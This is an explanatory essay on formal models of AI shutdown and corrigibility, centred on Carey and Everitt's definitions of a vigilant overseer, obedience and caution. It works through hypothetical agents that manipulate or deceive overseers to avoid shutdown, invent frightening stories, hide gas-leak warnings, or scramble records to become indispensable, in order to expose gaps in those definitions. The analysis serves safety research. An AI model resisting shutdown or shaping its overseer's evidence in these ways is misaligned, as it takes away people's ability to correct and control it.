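# How formal models of AI shutdown define a vigilant and unmanipulated overseer

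## What is the shutdown problem, and why does it depend on the overseer?

The shutdown problem is how to design an AI system that stops when the people responsible for it ask it to, and that does not interfere with whether they ask. The system is an agent, meaning it takes in information and chooses actions in pursuit of some goal. The person who can ask it to stop is its overseer.

Shutting down a simple machine is hardly a problem, since an engineer can wire a button to its power supply. In *Corrigibility*, Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) locate the difficulty in agents capable enough to consider disabling the shutdown code, physically blocking the button, psychologically manipulating the programmers so that they don't press it, or building new agents that have no button. Manipulation differs from the other three because all the safety equipment still works, but nobody presses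 the button.

### Why an agent might avoid shutdown

The usual argument relies on expected utility, the standard account of how to choose when outcomes are uncertain. Each possible outcome has a utility, a number for how good it is. The expected utility of an act is the average of those numbers, each weighted by the probability that the act leads to that outcome. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice*, a walker puts the chance of rain at 0.6. Carrying an umbrella means staying dry but encumbered, which is worth 5 in any weather. Leaving it at home means getting wet if it rains (0) and walking dry and unburdened if it doesn't (10). The expected utility of leaving it is 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, which is less than 5, so the walker should take the umbrella.

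An AI agent can face the same kind of choice as the walker, with the uncertain event being whether the programmers press its off switch. Suppose the agent's task is worth 10 to it if it keeps running and 2 if it is shut down, and the programmers will shut it down with probability one half. If the agent works normally, its expected utility is 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 2 = 6. If it spends some effort on deceiving the programmers, the task is worth only 9 if it keeps running, but the chance of shutdown falls to one in ten. Its expected utility is then 0.9 × 9 + 0.1 × 2 = 8.3, so it does better by deceiving them.

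Soares and colleagues prove the general version of this. If an agent values shutdown too little, it will give up something else it values to make the button less likely to be pressed. An agent that values shutdown too highly has reason to get the button pressed, perhaps by deliberately doing harm so that its programmers press it.

The agent keeps itself running because it must be running to complete its task, so the argument doesn't require malice or a survival instinct. The same reasoning applies to attempts to change its goal. Even if the agent learns that its programmers meant to give it a different goal, it will judge the proposed change by its current goal, and by that standard the change looks bad.

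Soares and colleagues claim that the incentive to resist shutdown holds for almost any utility function, which leaves room for exceptions. Goldstein (2024), in *Shutdown-seeking AI*, contrasts a machine whose goal is to make paperclips, which might take measures against anyone turning it off, with a machine whose goal is its own shutdown. The second machine will press its off switch if it has access to it. So the incentive comes from the machine's goal and situation, not from intelligence as such. The argument also assumes an agent that maximises expected utility, which a real system may resemble only loosely.

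### Why obedience alone does not protect a misled overseer

Even if engineers solve these problems and build an agent that reliably stops on request, the overseer's safety still depends on how good their requests are.

Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, use the running example of a future, highly competent chatbot whose training rewards it for the time a person spends talking to it. Only some people benefit from the conversation. The chatbot may be able to steer the conversation in ways that affect whether the person asks to end it. It may also be able to continue after they ask, by opening a new window. Keeping the person in control means preventing both, but a guarantee that the chatbot will obey requests prevents only the second.

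An example in the paper's appendix shows that an agent can obey every request it receives and still leave the overseer no better off than shutdown would. The overseer is equally likely to prefer shutdown or to prefer that the agent continue, and if the agent leaves them alone, they ask for shutdown exactly when they prefer it. Instead, the agent manipulates them first and then follows whatever request they make. The manipulation makes them sometimes fail to ask for shutdown when they would have preferred it. In the bad case, the overseer ends up at −4, on a scale where 0 is neutral, and their average is −1/4.

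A safety claim about an off switch has to include a claim about the person who controls it. Carey and Everitt call this person vigilant if they ask for shutdown whenever their evidence calls for it. An overseer can fail to do this without any influence from the agent, by not paying attention or not having the facts. The agent's role is different because the agent may have a reason to cause the failure.

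### Four criteria, one of them undefined

Soares and colleagues were after something wider than a working off switch. They wanted corrigibility, the property of accepting outside correction in general, and they listed four things that it includes at a minimum:

1. The agent tolerates, and preferably assists, its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off.
2. It does not attempt to manipulate or deceive them.
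3. It tends to repair safety measures such as shutdown buttons if they break, or at least tells the programmers about the breakage.
4. It preserves the programmers' ability to correct it or shut it down, even as it modifies itself or creates new systems. Any agent that it builds must therefore be corrigible too.

Most of these requirements could conceivably be tested by pressing the button, cutting a wire, or inspecting whatever the agent has built. The ban on manipulation is harder to test because *Corrigibility* doesn't define manipulation. The closest it comes is a formal condition that picks out actions that set back the agent's ordinary task and make the programmers less likely to press the button, like the deception in the numerical example above. Soares and colleagues say this condition is neither necessary nor sufficient for manipulation. Their counterexample is an agent that takes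 extra trouble to make sure a new subagent is corrigible. The extra work sets back its ordinary task, and seeing it reassures the programmers, who become less likely to press the button. The action meets the condition even though the programmers have good grounds to feel reassured.

The paper's formal requirements on the agent's utility function no longer use the word "manipulate". Instead, the utility function must give the agent no incentive to prevent or cause a press of the shutdown button. This requirement is simpler, but it concerns the agent's reasons for acting, and an agent without those reasons may not leave its overseer well informed.

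Soares and colleagues think a rough definition of manipulation would not be enough, even if the agent lost utility whenever it did something the definition covered. An agent that still gained from changing its programmers' beliefs would have a reason to look for exotic ways of changing them that fall outside the definition. Soares and colleagues would not want this search to run at all, even if they expected it to fail.

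The word "attempt" is a further complication because, as Carey and Everitt point out, it makes corrigibility depend partly on what the agent intends. Their own conditions refer only to the agent's behaviour and its consequences. They prefer this because an outsider can test behaviour without access to the agent's internals.

### Causal influence diagrams and interventions

Describing an agent's influence on its overseer precisely requires a notation for what affects what. Carey and Everitt use one that builds on causal graphs, which *Causality: A Brief Introduction* (Hammond, Everitt and colleagues, 2023) explains with the example of a garden sprinkler. The sprinkler is on with a probability of 30%. If it is on, the grass is certain to turn green, and if it is off, the grass turns green with a probability of 30%. An arrow runs from the sprinkler to the grass. Each variable has a rule that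 gives its value, or the probabilities of its values, based on the variables whose arrows point into it.

An intervention, written do(X=x), replaces the rule that normally determines X with the fixed value x and leaves all the other rules unchanged. This is different from learning that X has the value x. Someone who sees green grass should raise their estimate that the sprinkler was on from 30% to about 59% (0.3 divided by 0.51, the overall probability of green grass). But if they paint the grass green, which is the intervention do(grass = green), their estimate should stay at 30%, because influence runs only in the direction of the arrows.

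A causal influence diagram adds an agent to such a graph. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) defines it as a graph with no loops, whose variables are divided into decisions, utilities and everything else. Utilities have no outgoing arrows. An arrow into a decision marks something the agent can observe when it decides. Decisions are the only variables that come without a rule, because the agent has to supply one.

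The agent's full set of such rules is its policy, written π, which specifies what the agent will do for every observation it could make, including those that never come up. In the garden example, suppose Mr Jones wants green grass and can see whether it is raining. Any policy that turns the sprinkler on when it is dry is optimal, whatever he does in the rain. Once a policy is in place, every variable has a rule and the diagram works like any other causal model. One can then compute the probability of each outcome under π, and so the expected utility, written E^π[U].

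Everitt and colleagues give an example closer to the present subject. A recommendation system chooses posts to get clicks from a user. The posts affect clicks both directly and by changing the user's opinions. The designers want the system to choose posts that suit the user's interests, not to push polarising content to make the user's clicks more predictable. In the diagram, the influence that worries them is the path from posts to opinions to clicks. We can find this path by following the arrows, but the diagram doesn't show which changes of opinion count as manipulation.

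### The general shutdown problem

Carey and Everitt define a shutdown problem as any model of this kind with one agent, two decisions, and a path

D1 → H → D2 → S → U

in which the letters stand for the following:

- D1 is what the agent does before the overseer makes a request.
- H is the request. H=0 asks for shutdown.
- D2 is what the agent decides to do after the request.
- S is whether shutdown has happened. S=0 means that the agent has stopped, along with any agents it created.
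- U is how good the outcome is for the human, with 0 as the neutral level.

Each arrow may pass through further variables, and a particular model may contain other variables and arrows. The dependence on the overseer comes from the first arrow, because any effect D1 has on H carries over to everything downstream, however well the rest of the chain works.

The decision to obey, D2, and the shutdown itself, S, need separate variables because either can happen without the other. An agent may decide to stop but be unable to, because at D1 it created other agents that do not take orders and are still at work. Or an overseer may unplug a robot, in which case the request stops it directly, whatever the robot decides.

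The separation also depends heavily on what counts as S=0, which is hard to define for an advanced system. Soares and colleagues ask what an agent should do if the shutdown signal arrives while it is constructing a building. Halting the heavy machinery at once might endanger people nearby, but dismantling what it has built might keep parts of the agent running for days. Carey and Everitt mention a system in charge of an electricity network, which may be dangerous to switch off directly. They suggest that the agent should ideally stop influencing the world and responsibly hand control back to the user. This is a reasonable description of the aim, but it is not yet a test that one could apply.

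The model treats the overseer as part of the agent's environment. A fixed rule determines the overseer's request, H, from their circumstances, so H is not a decision in the technical sense. The rule can be anything, so the overseer may be shrewd, careless or easily fooled. The off-switch game of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, an earlier model, is more restrictive because it assumes the human is at least approximately rational.

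U measures how well the human fares, even if the agent was trained for something else. For example, an agent trained to increase conversation time still has a policy, and U measures how good that policy is for the human. The model by Soares and colleagues had no such variable. It included only the programmers' first attempt to write down their own goals, which might be wrong.

A single yes-or-no request is much simpler than the back-and-forth of real supervision. Carey and Everitt defend the simplification by arguing that a system that has shut down is unlikely to resist further correction. They also note that one can divide a longer interaction into snapshots, where D2 is the agent's current decision and D1 is all its earlier decisions.

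### The chatbot model

The chatbot is the simplest example of this structure, with one variable for each letter on the path and another for what the user is like. Carey and Everitt specify it as follows.

The variable l represents whether the user likes the chat. It is 1 if the conversation is good for them and 0 if it is not, each with probability 1/2. Carey and Everitt call l a latent value, meaning that the chatbot cannot observe it directly.

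D1 is the agent's choice of m. The chatbot either manipulates the user (m = 1) or refrains (m = 0).

**h = m XOR l.** This is the user's request, with h = 0 for "stop" and h = 1 for "carry on". XOR, short for "exclusive or", gives 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1, and 0 otherwise. The four possible cases are:

| | Chat is bad for the user (l = 0) | Chat is good for the user (l = 1) |
|---|---|---|
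| No manipulation (m = 0) | h = 0, asks to stop | h = 1, asks to carry on |
| Manipulation (m = 1) | h = 1, asks to carry on | h = 0, asks to stop |

The request matches what is good for the user unless the chatbot manipulates them, in which case it is always the opposite. This picture is crude, since a chatbot with the goal of keeping users in conversation would presumably manipulate only those who were about to leave, but it makes the damage to the request easy to see.

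**The agent chooses o, which is 0 or 1.** This is D2, the decision the chatbot makes after the request. Carey and Everitt label it "obey", which can mislead at first because o = 1 means carrying on. The agent obeys when it sets o equal to h.

Here s = o, meaning the chat ends if the chatbot decides to end it and otherwise continues. The general definition allows a system to decide to stop without stopping, but this example does not. A chatbot that opens a new window after the user has asked it to stop picks o = 1 when h = 0.

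**u = s(2l − 1)** measures how the user fares. The term in brackets converts l from 0 or 1 to −1 or +1. If the chat continues (s = 1), the user gains 1 when it is good for them and loses 1 when it is bad. If the chat ends (s = 0), u is 0 whatever the value of l. Manipulation does not appear in the equation, so it affects u only through its effect on the request and the chatbot's response to that request.

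A policy for the chatbot consists of a value for m and a rule that sets o for each request it might receive. The rule can be to follow the request, do the opposite, always carry on or always stop. Since m has two possible values, there are eight policies that don't involve chance.

The do-notation works here as it did in the garden. If a chatbot that does not manipulate hears the user ask it to stop, it can infer that l = 0, because only a user for whom the chat is bad would ask. Under do(H=0), the request comes from outside the model, as if someone else had typed it, so it carries no information about the user, and l is still equally likely to be 0 or 1. The intervention does show how the chatbot would respond to a request to stop, even under a policy that would otherwise prevent such a request from ever arriving.

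## What does it mean for an overseer to be vigilant?

Carey and Everitt turn the idea of an overseer who asks for shutdown whenever their evidence calls for it into a single if-then statement:

**If E^π[U | pa^H] < E^π[U_{S=0} | pa^H], then H = 0.**

Here pa^H is the overseer's evidence, meaning the values of all variables with an arrow into the request H. These variables are usually called the "parents" of H, which "pa" abbreviates. The left side is the human's expected utility given that evidence, if events unfold as they actually will under the agent's policy π. The right side averages the human's utility over the same possible situations, but with the intervention do(S=0) imposing shutdown from outside.

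Suppose a household robot is cooking and its overseer smells smoke. In half of the situations that produce this smell, the robot is burning the kitchen down, and letting it continue is worth −6. In the other half, the smoke comes from a neighbour's barbecue, and letting the robot continue produces a dinner worth +2. The expected value of letting it continue is therefore 0.5 × (−6) + 0.5 × 2 = −2. If shutdown is worth 0, a vigilant overseer has to request it, even though the kitchen is not on fire in half of these situations.

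Vigilance concerns whether the agent should stop from this point on. The intervention on S changes only what comes after S, so anything the agent has already done counts equally on both sides of the comparison. If the robot broke a window earlier, for a loss of 3, both expectations fall by 3 and the result of the comparison doesn't change.

Carey and Everitt also give an informal version, in which the human asks for shutdown whenever letting the agent continue has negative expected utility. This agrees with the formula only if shutdown is worth 0. If continuing is worth +1 and stopping +3, the formula requires a request but the informal version does not. If an agent runs an electricity network, continuing might be worth −1 and a sudden stop −5, and then only the informal version requires a request. An agent could avoid shutdown requests by making itself indispensable in this way, so Carey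 and Everitt add a separate condition, caution, to prevent that.

The definition specifies when a vigilant overseer must ask for shutdown, but it does not rule out asking at other times.

### A condition on every run

An overseer may respond well on one occasion and badly on another, so Carey and Everitt introduce a variable C that records whether the if-then statement holds in each run of the model. C is 1 if the statement fails, meaning that shutdown was better in expectation, given the evidence, and the overseer did not ask for it. Otherwise, C is 0.

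A policy "ensures vigilance" if P^π(C=0) = 1, meaning the probability of such a lapse is zero. Evidence that never arises under the policy doesn't matter, but even a one-in-a-million chance of a lapse breaks the condition. A lapse that wastes a minute counts the same as one that causes a death, because C does not measure harm.

Vigilance, P^π(C=0) = 1, is a requirement on the agent's policy, even though the word describes the overseer. Suppose the chatbot's user falls asleep with the conversation running and never asks it to stop. The chatbot has not manipulated anyone, and it would obey if the user woke up and asked. But C = 1 in the half of cases where the chat is bad for the user, because the chat continues without a request to stop. The chatbot therefore does not ensure vigilance. To do so, it would have to wake the user or end the chat itself.

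So the requirement deliberately goes beyond a ban on manipulation. In a comment on the Effective Altruism Forum post *Winners of AI Alignment Awards Research Contest*, the presenter of Carey and Everitt's paper argues that anyone who relies on non-manipulation must show that it leads to vigilance. That means showing that the human will be able to give adequate instructions if the AI system merely refrains from intentional manipulation. Without such an argument, the commenter prefers to aim for adequate instructions directly.

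*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) turns the same condition into an assumption about the human. It uses a version of the off-switch game in which the agent and the overseer observe different parts of the situation. The agent may send a message, and then it either disables the switch and acts, waits for the overseer's reply, or switches itself off. The overseer's evidence is their own observation, the agent's message and the agent's move. Nayebi assumes that the overseer is vigilant given this evidence, and uses the assumption to prove that the overseer will not end up worse off than neutral. The agent's utility function doesn't reward it for making the overseer vigilant, so the guarantee doesn't cover the sleeping user.

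### The agent's real policy, not the overseer's beliefs

Carey and Everitt specify that the expectations use the agent's actual policy, "past and future". This includes what the agent will do after the request, which the overseer may have no way of knowing.

Suppose two office assistants have behaved identically so far. One will go on to finish a report, worth +1, and the other will delete the company's files, worth −5. Their overseers have seen the same things, and both let the assistant carry on. The first overseer is vigilant and the second is not, although neither was more careful or better informed. Carey and Everitt accept that vigilance depends on the agent in this way, and they describe shutdown instructability, their full safety condition, as a joint property of an agent and a particular human.

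The formula for vigilance does not include the overseer's opinion of the agent or their reasons for requesting shutdown. An overseer who thinks the second assistant is trustworthy must still have asked for shutdown to count as vigilant. If an overseer asks because they dislike the assistant's tone of voice, they are vigilant as long as they ask on every occasion that calls for it.

Other accounts of oversight require more than vigilance. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) counts an overseer as effective only if they have causal power, access to the relevant knowledge, self-control and fitting intentions, which include wanting to do the job properly. The person who objects to the tone of voice could fail on knowledge or intentions and still be vigilant. The forum comment also requires more of a vigilant human than the formula does, namely "to be able to know" whether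 the agent will harm them. The formula can hold without such knowledge, although Carey and Everitt remark that more information about the agent's future behaviour lets an overseer stay vigilant with fewer requests for shutdown.

We can apply the definition without knowing what a person is thinking, which is a strength. But this also makes "vigilant" a misleading word, because the formula describes something closer to "never lets a bad run go on, for whatever reason".

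### Four policies in the chatbot model

In the chatbot model, for example, a user's request is h = m XOR l, where l is whether the chat is good for the user and m is whether the chatbot manipulates them. The request depends on both variables, so both belong to pa^H. "Evidence" in this technical sense includes m because manipulation influences the request, whether or not the user notices it.

The table lists the four policies in which the chatbot either follows the request or does the opposite. Carey and Everitt discuss respect-obey and manipulate-invert, and the names of the other two follow the same pattern.

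| Policy | Chat is bad for the user (l = 0) | Chat is good for the user (l = 1) | Average u | Is the user vigilant? | Does the chatbot obey? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Respect-obey (m = 0, o = h) | User asks to stop, chat ends, u = 0 | User asks to carry on, chat continues, u = 1 | 1/2 | Always | Yes |
| Manipulate-obey (m = 1, o = h) | User asks to carry on, chat continues, u = −1 | User asks to stop, chat ends, u = 0 | −1/2 | Half the time | Yes |
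| Manipulate-invert (m = 1, o = 1 − h) | User asks to carry on, chat ends, u = 0 | User asks to stop, chat continues, u = 1 | 1/2 | Always | No |
| Respect-invert (m = 0, o = 1 − h) | User asks to stop, chat continues, u = −1 | User asks to carry on, chat ends, u = 0 | −1/2 | Always | No |

Ending the chat is worth 0 whatever l is, so the overseer fails to be vigilant only if the chat continues at u = −1 without a request to stop. In the table, this happens only under manipulate-obey when the chat is bad for the user, in which case C is 1 with probability 1/2.

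Carey and Everitt present respect-obey as the satisfactory policy. Under it, the user is vigilant, the chatbot obeys, and ending the chat does not harm the user.

The manipulate-invert row is surprising because the definition does not require a request to stop when l = 0, even though the chatbot has inverted the user's requests and most people would say the user can no longer supervise anything. The expectation uses the chatbot's real policy, under which a request to continue ends the chat. The user's expected utility when l = 0 is therefore 0, the same as with shutdown. The user does as well as under respect-obey, averaging 1/2, but is not in control, because if someone else typed "stop" on the user's behalf, the chat would continue.

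Under respect-invert, the user counts as vigilant because they ask to stop exactly when the chat is bad for them. The chatbot ignores the request and the user ends up with a utility of −1/2, so vigilance doesn't protect a user if the chatbot doesn't obey.

In four more policies without chance, the chatbot ignores the request, and each policy averages 0. If the chatbot always ends the chat, the user is vigilant with or without manipulation, because no bad chat continues. If it always carries on, an unmanipulated user is vigilant, since they ask to stop whenever they should, while a manipulated user lapses half the time. Manipulation doesn't leave that user worse off, because the chatbot would have ignored them anyway, but C still reflects their wrong requests.

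### Vigilance when the agent obeys

In the first row of the table, the chat is bad for the user, and they ask to stop. The chatbot will obey, so their expected utility is 0. The definition's "if" clause requires an expected utility less than 0, so it is false for this user. This is surprising because one would expect a user who asks for shutdown when it is better to be the model case of the definition.

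The same thing happens with any obedient agent, as follows from the definition. Suppose the evidence settles that the overseer will request shutdown. Since the agent obeys, it is certain to shut down, and imposing shutdown from outside makes no difference. The two expectations are then equal, so the "if" clause, which requires one to be less than the other, is false. The clause can be true only where the overseer lets the agent run, and in that case the overseer has failed to be vigilant. The overseer of an obedient agent is therefore vigilant if they never leave it running when, on their evidence, shutdown would have been better, and only then. Carey and Everitt use the fact that certain shutdown makes the expectations equal in one of their appendix proofs, but they don't draw this conclusion about obedient agents.

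The wording depends on the assumption that the evidence determines whether the overseer requests shutdown. Some erratic overseers respond to the same evidence differently on different days. Suppose one requests shutdown only half the time when continuing is worth −1. Their expected utility is −1/2, so the "if" clause is true every day, but they lapse only on the days when they don't request shutdown. The result is the same, because a harmful run continues on those days.

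Nayebi's version of the condition avoids the oddity. Whatever the overseer replies, it compares the utility if the agent's action goes ahead with the utility if it doesn't. For the user whose chat is bad for them, these are −1 and 0, so the clause is true and they satisfy the condition by asking to stop. This version is easier to read and counts the same requests as lapses in the chatbot example. A lapse can only occur when the overseer lets the agent proceed, and in that case the two versions' comparisons agree if the agent is obedient.

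### The frightened overseer

An overseer who asks for shutdown in every situation is always vigilant, because H = 0 makes the if-then statement true whatever the expectations are. Carey and Everitt note this. It is sensible if the aim is to prevent harm, since an overseer who knows nothing about an agent can still refuse to let it run.

An agent can therefore ensure vigilance by frightening people. Suppose the chatbot tells every user a made-up story that hackers are listening in. They all ask to stop, and the chatbot obeys. Every user is vigilant in every run, but half of them have lost a conversation that would have been good for them, and the average falls from the 1/2 of respect-obey to 0. If the fright itself harms each user by 0.2, it lowers both sides of the comparison equally and the users remain vigilant. The harm matters only for the condition of caution, because shutting down then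 leaves them at −0.2.

Carey and Everitt acknowledge that an agent might manipulate a human into being vigilant, as long as other good things it does make up for the harm of the manipulation.

Researchers disagree over whether it is wrong for an agent to push its overseer towards shutdown. In a formulation by Elliott Thornley, an agent must not try to cause or prevent the pressing of its shutdown button. Thorstad (2026) discusses this formulation in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* and keeps only the ban on preventing a shutdown request, because he thinks encouraging shutdown may not be bad when the agent's actions would lead to catastrophe. An agent that discovers a dangerous fault in itself and reports it is causing a shutdown request, and most people would want it to make that report.

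That reason concerns catastrophes and is a good one for true alarms, but it doesn't excuse the story about the hackers, which deprives people of something worthwhile without protecting them from anything. Nayebi is stricter, saying that an agent must not seek to have its own button pressed, but the scheme also distinguishes true messages from false ones by penalising the false ones. Nayebi explains that truthful communication removes the incentive to talk the human into pressing the switch "for false reasons". The definition of vigilance doesn't mention truth, so it treats useful and invented alarms alike, because both lead to H = 0, which is always acceptable.

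This gap mostly affects usefulness. An overseer who asks for shutdown too often loses the agent's benefits, but does not suffer the kind of harm the off switch exists to prevent. Missing information can do more damage than too many shutdown requests.

### The hidden warning

Whether an overseer is vigilant depends on the evidence it has, and the agent may control that evidence. The following example, also derived from the definition, shows what can happen as a result.

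A household robot is about to cook, and there is a gas leak with probability 0.1. Letting the robot continue is worth −8 if there is a leak and +1 if there isn't. Shutting it down is worth 0. The robot has a leak sensor and decides whether the sensor's warning appears on a display the overseer can see.

If the robot hides the warning, the display is blank in every run. The overseer's expected utility from letting it carry on, given a blank display, is

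0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−8) = 0.1.

This is more than 0, so the definition doesn't require the overseer to request shutdown. An overseer who lets the robot cook is vigilant in every run, including the one in ten that ends at −8. The robot would obey a shutdown request, and shutting it down would do no harm. Vigilance, obedience and caution are therefore all satisfied, even though the robot knows about every leak.

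If the robot shows the warning, a vigilant overseer asks for shutdown when there is a leak and gets 0 in place of −8. Otherwise the robot cooks and they get 1. Their expected utility is

0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9.

Hiding the warning leaves the overseer worse off by 0.8 on average. If the robot's goal is to keep running, it benefits, because it now cooks in every run instead of nine in ten.

Carey and Everitt's main worry about manipulation is that agents will use threats or deception, or withhold information, to avoid shutdown. They claim that a cautious agent that ensures vigilance cannot influence the human in these ways. The robot seems to conflict with this claim, because it is cautious and ensures vigilance, yet avoids shutdown by withholding information.

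The claim does hold in a narrower form, when the leak is bad enough. If a leak has a utility of −10, the expected utility of carrying on with a blank display is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−10) = −0.1, and the definition requires the overseer to ask for shutdown every time the display is blank. An overseer who doesn't ask is no longer vigilant, so a robot that ensures vigilance cannot keep itself running by hiding the warning. It would have to show the sensor's readings so that the overseer could safely let it cook when there is no leak. This result requires a loss greater than 9, because with a smaller loss the expected benefit of the good runs outweighs the expected harm from hidden leaks.

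Outright lying gives the same results. Suppose the display reads "all clear" in every run, leak or no leak. An overseer who trusts it will believe that carrying on is worth +1. But the definition uses the robot's real policy, under which the message carries no information, so the expected utility is still 0.1 with the milder leak and −0.1 with the worse one. The trusting overseer is deceived in both cases, but is vigilant with the milder leak and not with the worse one, even though they had every reason to think that things were fine.

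An agent that interferes only when there is danger is easier to detect. Suppose the overseer can smell the gas, but the robot plays loud music to distract them whenever there is a leak and at no other time. The music influences the request, so it belongs to pa^H. Given the music, carrying on is worth −8, so the definition requires a request for shutdown. The distracted overseer doesn't make one, so C = 1 in one run in ten. The results for the overseer are the same as with the blank display and the milder leak, since the robot always cooks and the average is 0.1. The verdicts differ because the music gives the overseer different inputs in dangerous and safe runs, while the blank display makes those runs look alike.

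So Carey and Everitt's claim is right if it means that the agent cannot use any of these methods to get the overseer to leave it running when shutdown is better in expectation given the overseer's evidence. But it is wrong if it means that the overseer makes the request they would have made if the agent had told them what it knew. The two readings agree when the overseer's evidence already includes everything relevant that the agent knows. This is nearly true in the chatbot model, where the user's request responds directly to whether the chat is good for them, which may be why the difference doesn't come up there.

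The broader reading is easy to adopt by mistake. *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* (2024) uses a weaker notion of not resisting shutdown, which an agent can satisfy even if it resists for a while before shutting down. The paper says that shutdown instructability closes this gap, including the case where the agent inappropriately influences the decision to shut it down. Whether this is true depends on what "inappropriately" covers. The hidden warning changes the decision in one run in ten, and the story about the hackers changes it in half of them. The first agent meets all the conditions, and so does the second if its story causes no distress beyond the lost conversation.

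Adding a requirement of honesty would help only partly. In Nayebi's scheme, the agent gets +1 for truthfulness if every sentence it utters is true, and −1 otherwise. The robot that displays "all clear" during a leak would get −1, but the robot with the blank display would get +1, because it has uttered nothing and therefore nothing false. Ruling out the blank display would require a standard for what the overseer should have been told. The definition of vigilance contains no such standard, because it takes the overseer's evidence as given.

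## What does vigilance guarantee, and what else is needed?

A vigilant overseer can still come to harm. The agent may ignore their request to shut down, or it may have arranged things so that stopping it would be worse than letting it run. Carey and Everitt therefore add two more conditions, obedience and caution. They prove that if an agent is obedient and cautious and ensures vigilance, the human's expected utility is at least zero.

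### Obedience

An agent is obedient if

P^π(S=0 | do(H=0)) = 1.

In words, if someone imposes a request for shutdown from outside, the agent and any agents it created are certain to stop.

The intervention matters because some requests never come up in normal use. Suppose every user of a chatbot enjoys the conversation and nobody asks it to stop. The chatbot has never disobeyed a request to stop, but only because it has never received one.

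Carey and Everitt also define a weaker condition, obedience "on distribution", which covers only the requests that the overseer actually makes under the agent's policy:

P^π(S≠0, H=0) = 0.

The chatbot with contented users meets this condition even if it would ignore every request to stop.

Both versions tie the shutdown to a request, but *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* does not. It models an agent as moving step by step through a set of states, some of which count as safe because the agent cannot leave them after entering. For highly capable agents, not resisting shutdown means reaching a safe state within some expected number of steps. An agent that ignores its overseer for three days and stops on the fourth can pass this test. The paper acknowledges that its definition guarantees neither obedience nor vigilance. The definition can guarantee something like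 caution if only harmless shutdowns count as safe.

The weaker definition makes it possible to prove that good behaviour carries over to new environments. Suppose every policy whose reward is within ε of the best possible reaches a safe state in fewer than N steps on average. Then in a sufficiently similar environment, every policy within ε/2 of the best takes fewer than N + 1 steps, as long as it does not "play dead". Playing dead means entering a state that closely resembles shutdown but that the agent can leave. Carey and Everitt have no comparable result about new environments, but they do have one about changes in the human, discussed below.

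### Caution

Suppose an agent keeps a small firm's accounts and has scrambled the records so that only it can read them. Its work is now poor, and letting it continue is worth −5 to the owner. Shutting it down would leave the firm with no usable records, which is worth −10. A vigilant owner need not ask for shutdown, since −5 is better than −10, and the agent would obey if asked. Vigilance and obedience therefore both hold, but the owner is still worse off than at the neutral level of zero.

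Caution rules this case out by requiring that

E^π[U_{S=0}] ≥ 0.

This is the human's expected utility if someone imposes shutdown. The accounting agent fails, because shutdown leaves the owner at −10.

Carey and Everitt describe a cautious agent as one that "can always be shut down without disutility", but their formula is more lenient because it averages over all situations. A cautious agent may be harmful to switch off at night if people are left well enough off when it is switched off by day to make up for that harm. The formula also counts everything the agent did before the shutdown, so an agent can make itself indispensable and remain cautious if it has done enough good beforehand. Suppose the accounting agent had won the firm a contract worth 12 before it scrambled the records. Shutdown would then leave the owner at +2, and continuing would leave them at +7. The agent would now be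 cautious, but the owner would still lose 5 by switching it off, the same as without the contract.

### Why the three conditions guarantee a benefit

A policy is **shutdown instructable** if it is obedient, ensures vigilance and is cautious. It is **weakly shutdown instructable** if it ensures vigilance, is cautious and is obedient on distribution.

Proposition 6 in Carey and Everitt's paper is that every shutdown instructable policy is beneficial, meaning that E^π[U] ≥ 0. The proof goes through the different kinds of evidence that the overseer might have:

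1. Take any evidence pa^H that can occur under the policy. Suppose, for the sake of argument, that the agent's policy is worse than shutdown given this evidence, so that E^π[U | pa^H] < E^π[U_{S=0} | pa^H].
2. The agent ensures vigilance, so the overseer is certain to ask for shutdown.
3. The agent is obedient, so it is certain to stop. Obedience concerns imposed requests, but if the overseer is going to ask anyway, imposing the request changes nothing.
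4. If the agent is certain to stop, then imposing shutdown changes nothing either. The two expectations in step 1 must be equal, which contradicts the supposition. So for all evidence that can occur, E^π[U | pa^H] ≥ E^π[U_{S=0} | pa^H].
5. Now average both sides over the evidence, weighting each case by its probability. The shutdown comes after the evidence, so it does not affect these probabilities. The result is E^π[U] ≥ E^π[U_{S=0}].
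6. By caution, the right-hand side is at least 0. Therefore E^π[U] ≥ 0.

This proof is slightly shorter than the published one. Carey and Everitt split the evidence into cases where shutdown would be better and cases where it would not, and keep both groups in the sum. Step 4 shows that the first group is empty.

Only step 6 uses caution. Without caution, the human still does at least as well as they would under shutdown, which is the only guarantee the owner of the firm has. Step 3 requires obedience only to requests the overseer actually makes, so the weak form of shutdown instructability is enough for the result.

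Dropping any of the three conditions breaks the guarantee. In the chatbot model, the user's average utility is −1/2 if the chatbot manipulates them and then obeys, or if they are vigilant but it does the opposite of what they ask. The accounting agent lacks only caution, and its owner's utility is −5. A policy can still benefit the user on average without meeting all three conditions. Under the manipulate-invert policy, the chatbot manipulates the user and then does the opposite of what they ask, and the user's average utility is +1/2.

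The proof guarantees only that the AI system will not harm the overseer on average. The household robot that hides gas warnings meets all three conditions and its overseer averages 0.1, but one run in ten ends at −8. *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models* (Carey, 2024), a doctoral thesis that reprints the paper, leaves out this qualification and summarises the result as a guarantee that the system will not harm the overseer.

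Carey and Everitt respond by assuming that the utility numbers already reflect any aversion to risk. A household that dreads an explosion might rate a leak at −80. Given a blank display, letting the robot cook would then be worth 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−80) = −7.1, and a vigilant overseer would have to ask for shutdown. One can also shift the whole scale so that 0 marks whatever level of welfare one wants to require. Both answers depend heavily on U, which nobody has written down for a real person.

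### Agents that stop without being asked

Shutdown instructability needs an overseer who is always on duty. Carey and Everitt note that this may be impractical, and they define an alternative for agents that act on the overseer's interests without waiting for instructions. A policy is **shutdown aligned** if, for all evidence pa^H that can occur under it,

if E^π[U | pa^H] < E^π[U_{S=0} | pa^H], then P^π(S=0 | pa^H) = 1.

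Shutdown alignment has the same "if" clause as vigilance. When that condition holds, vigilance requires the overseer to ask for shutdown, while shutdown alignment requires the agent to stop whether or not anyone asks. If a user falls asleep during a conversation that is bad for them, a shutdown-aligned chatbot can end it without being asked.

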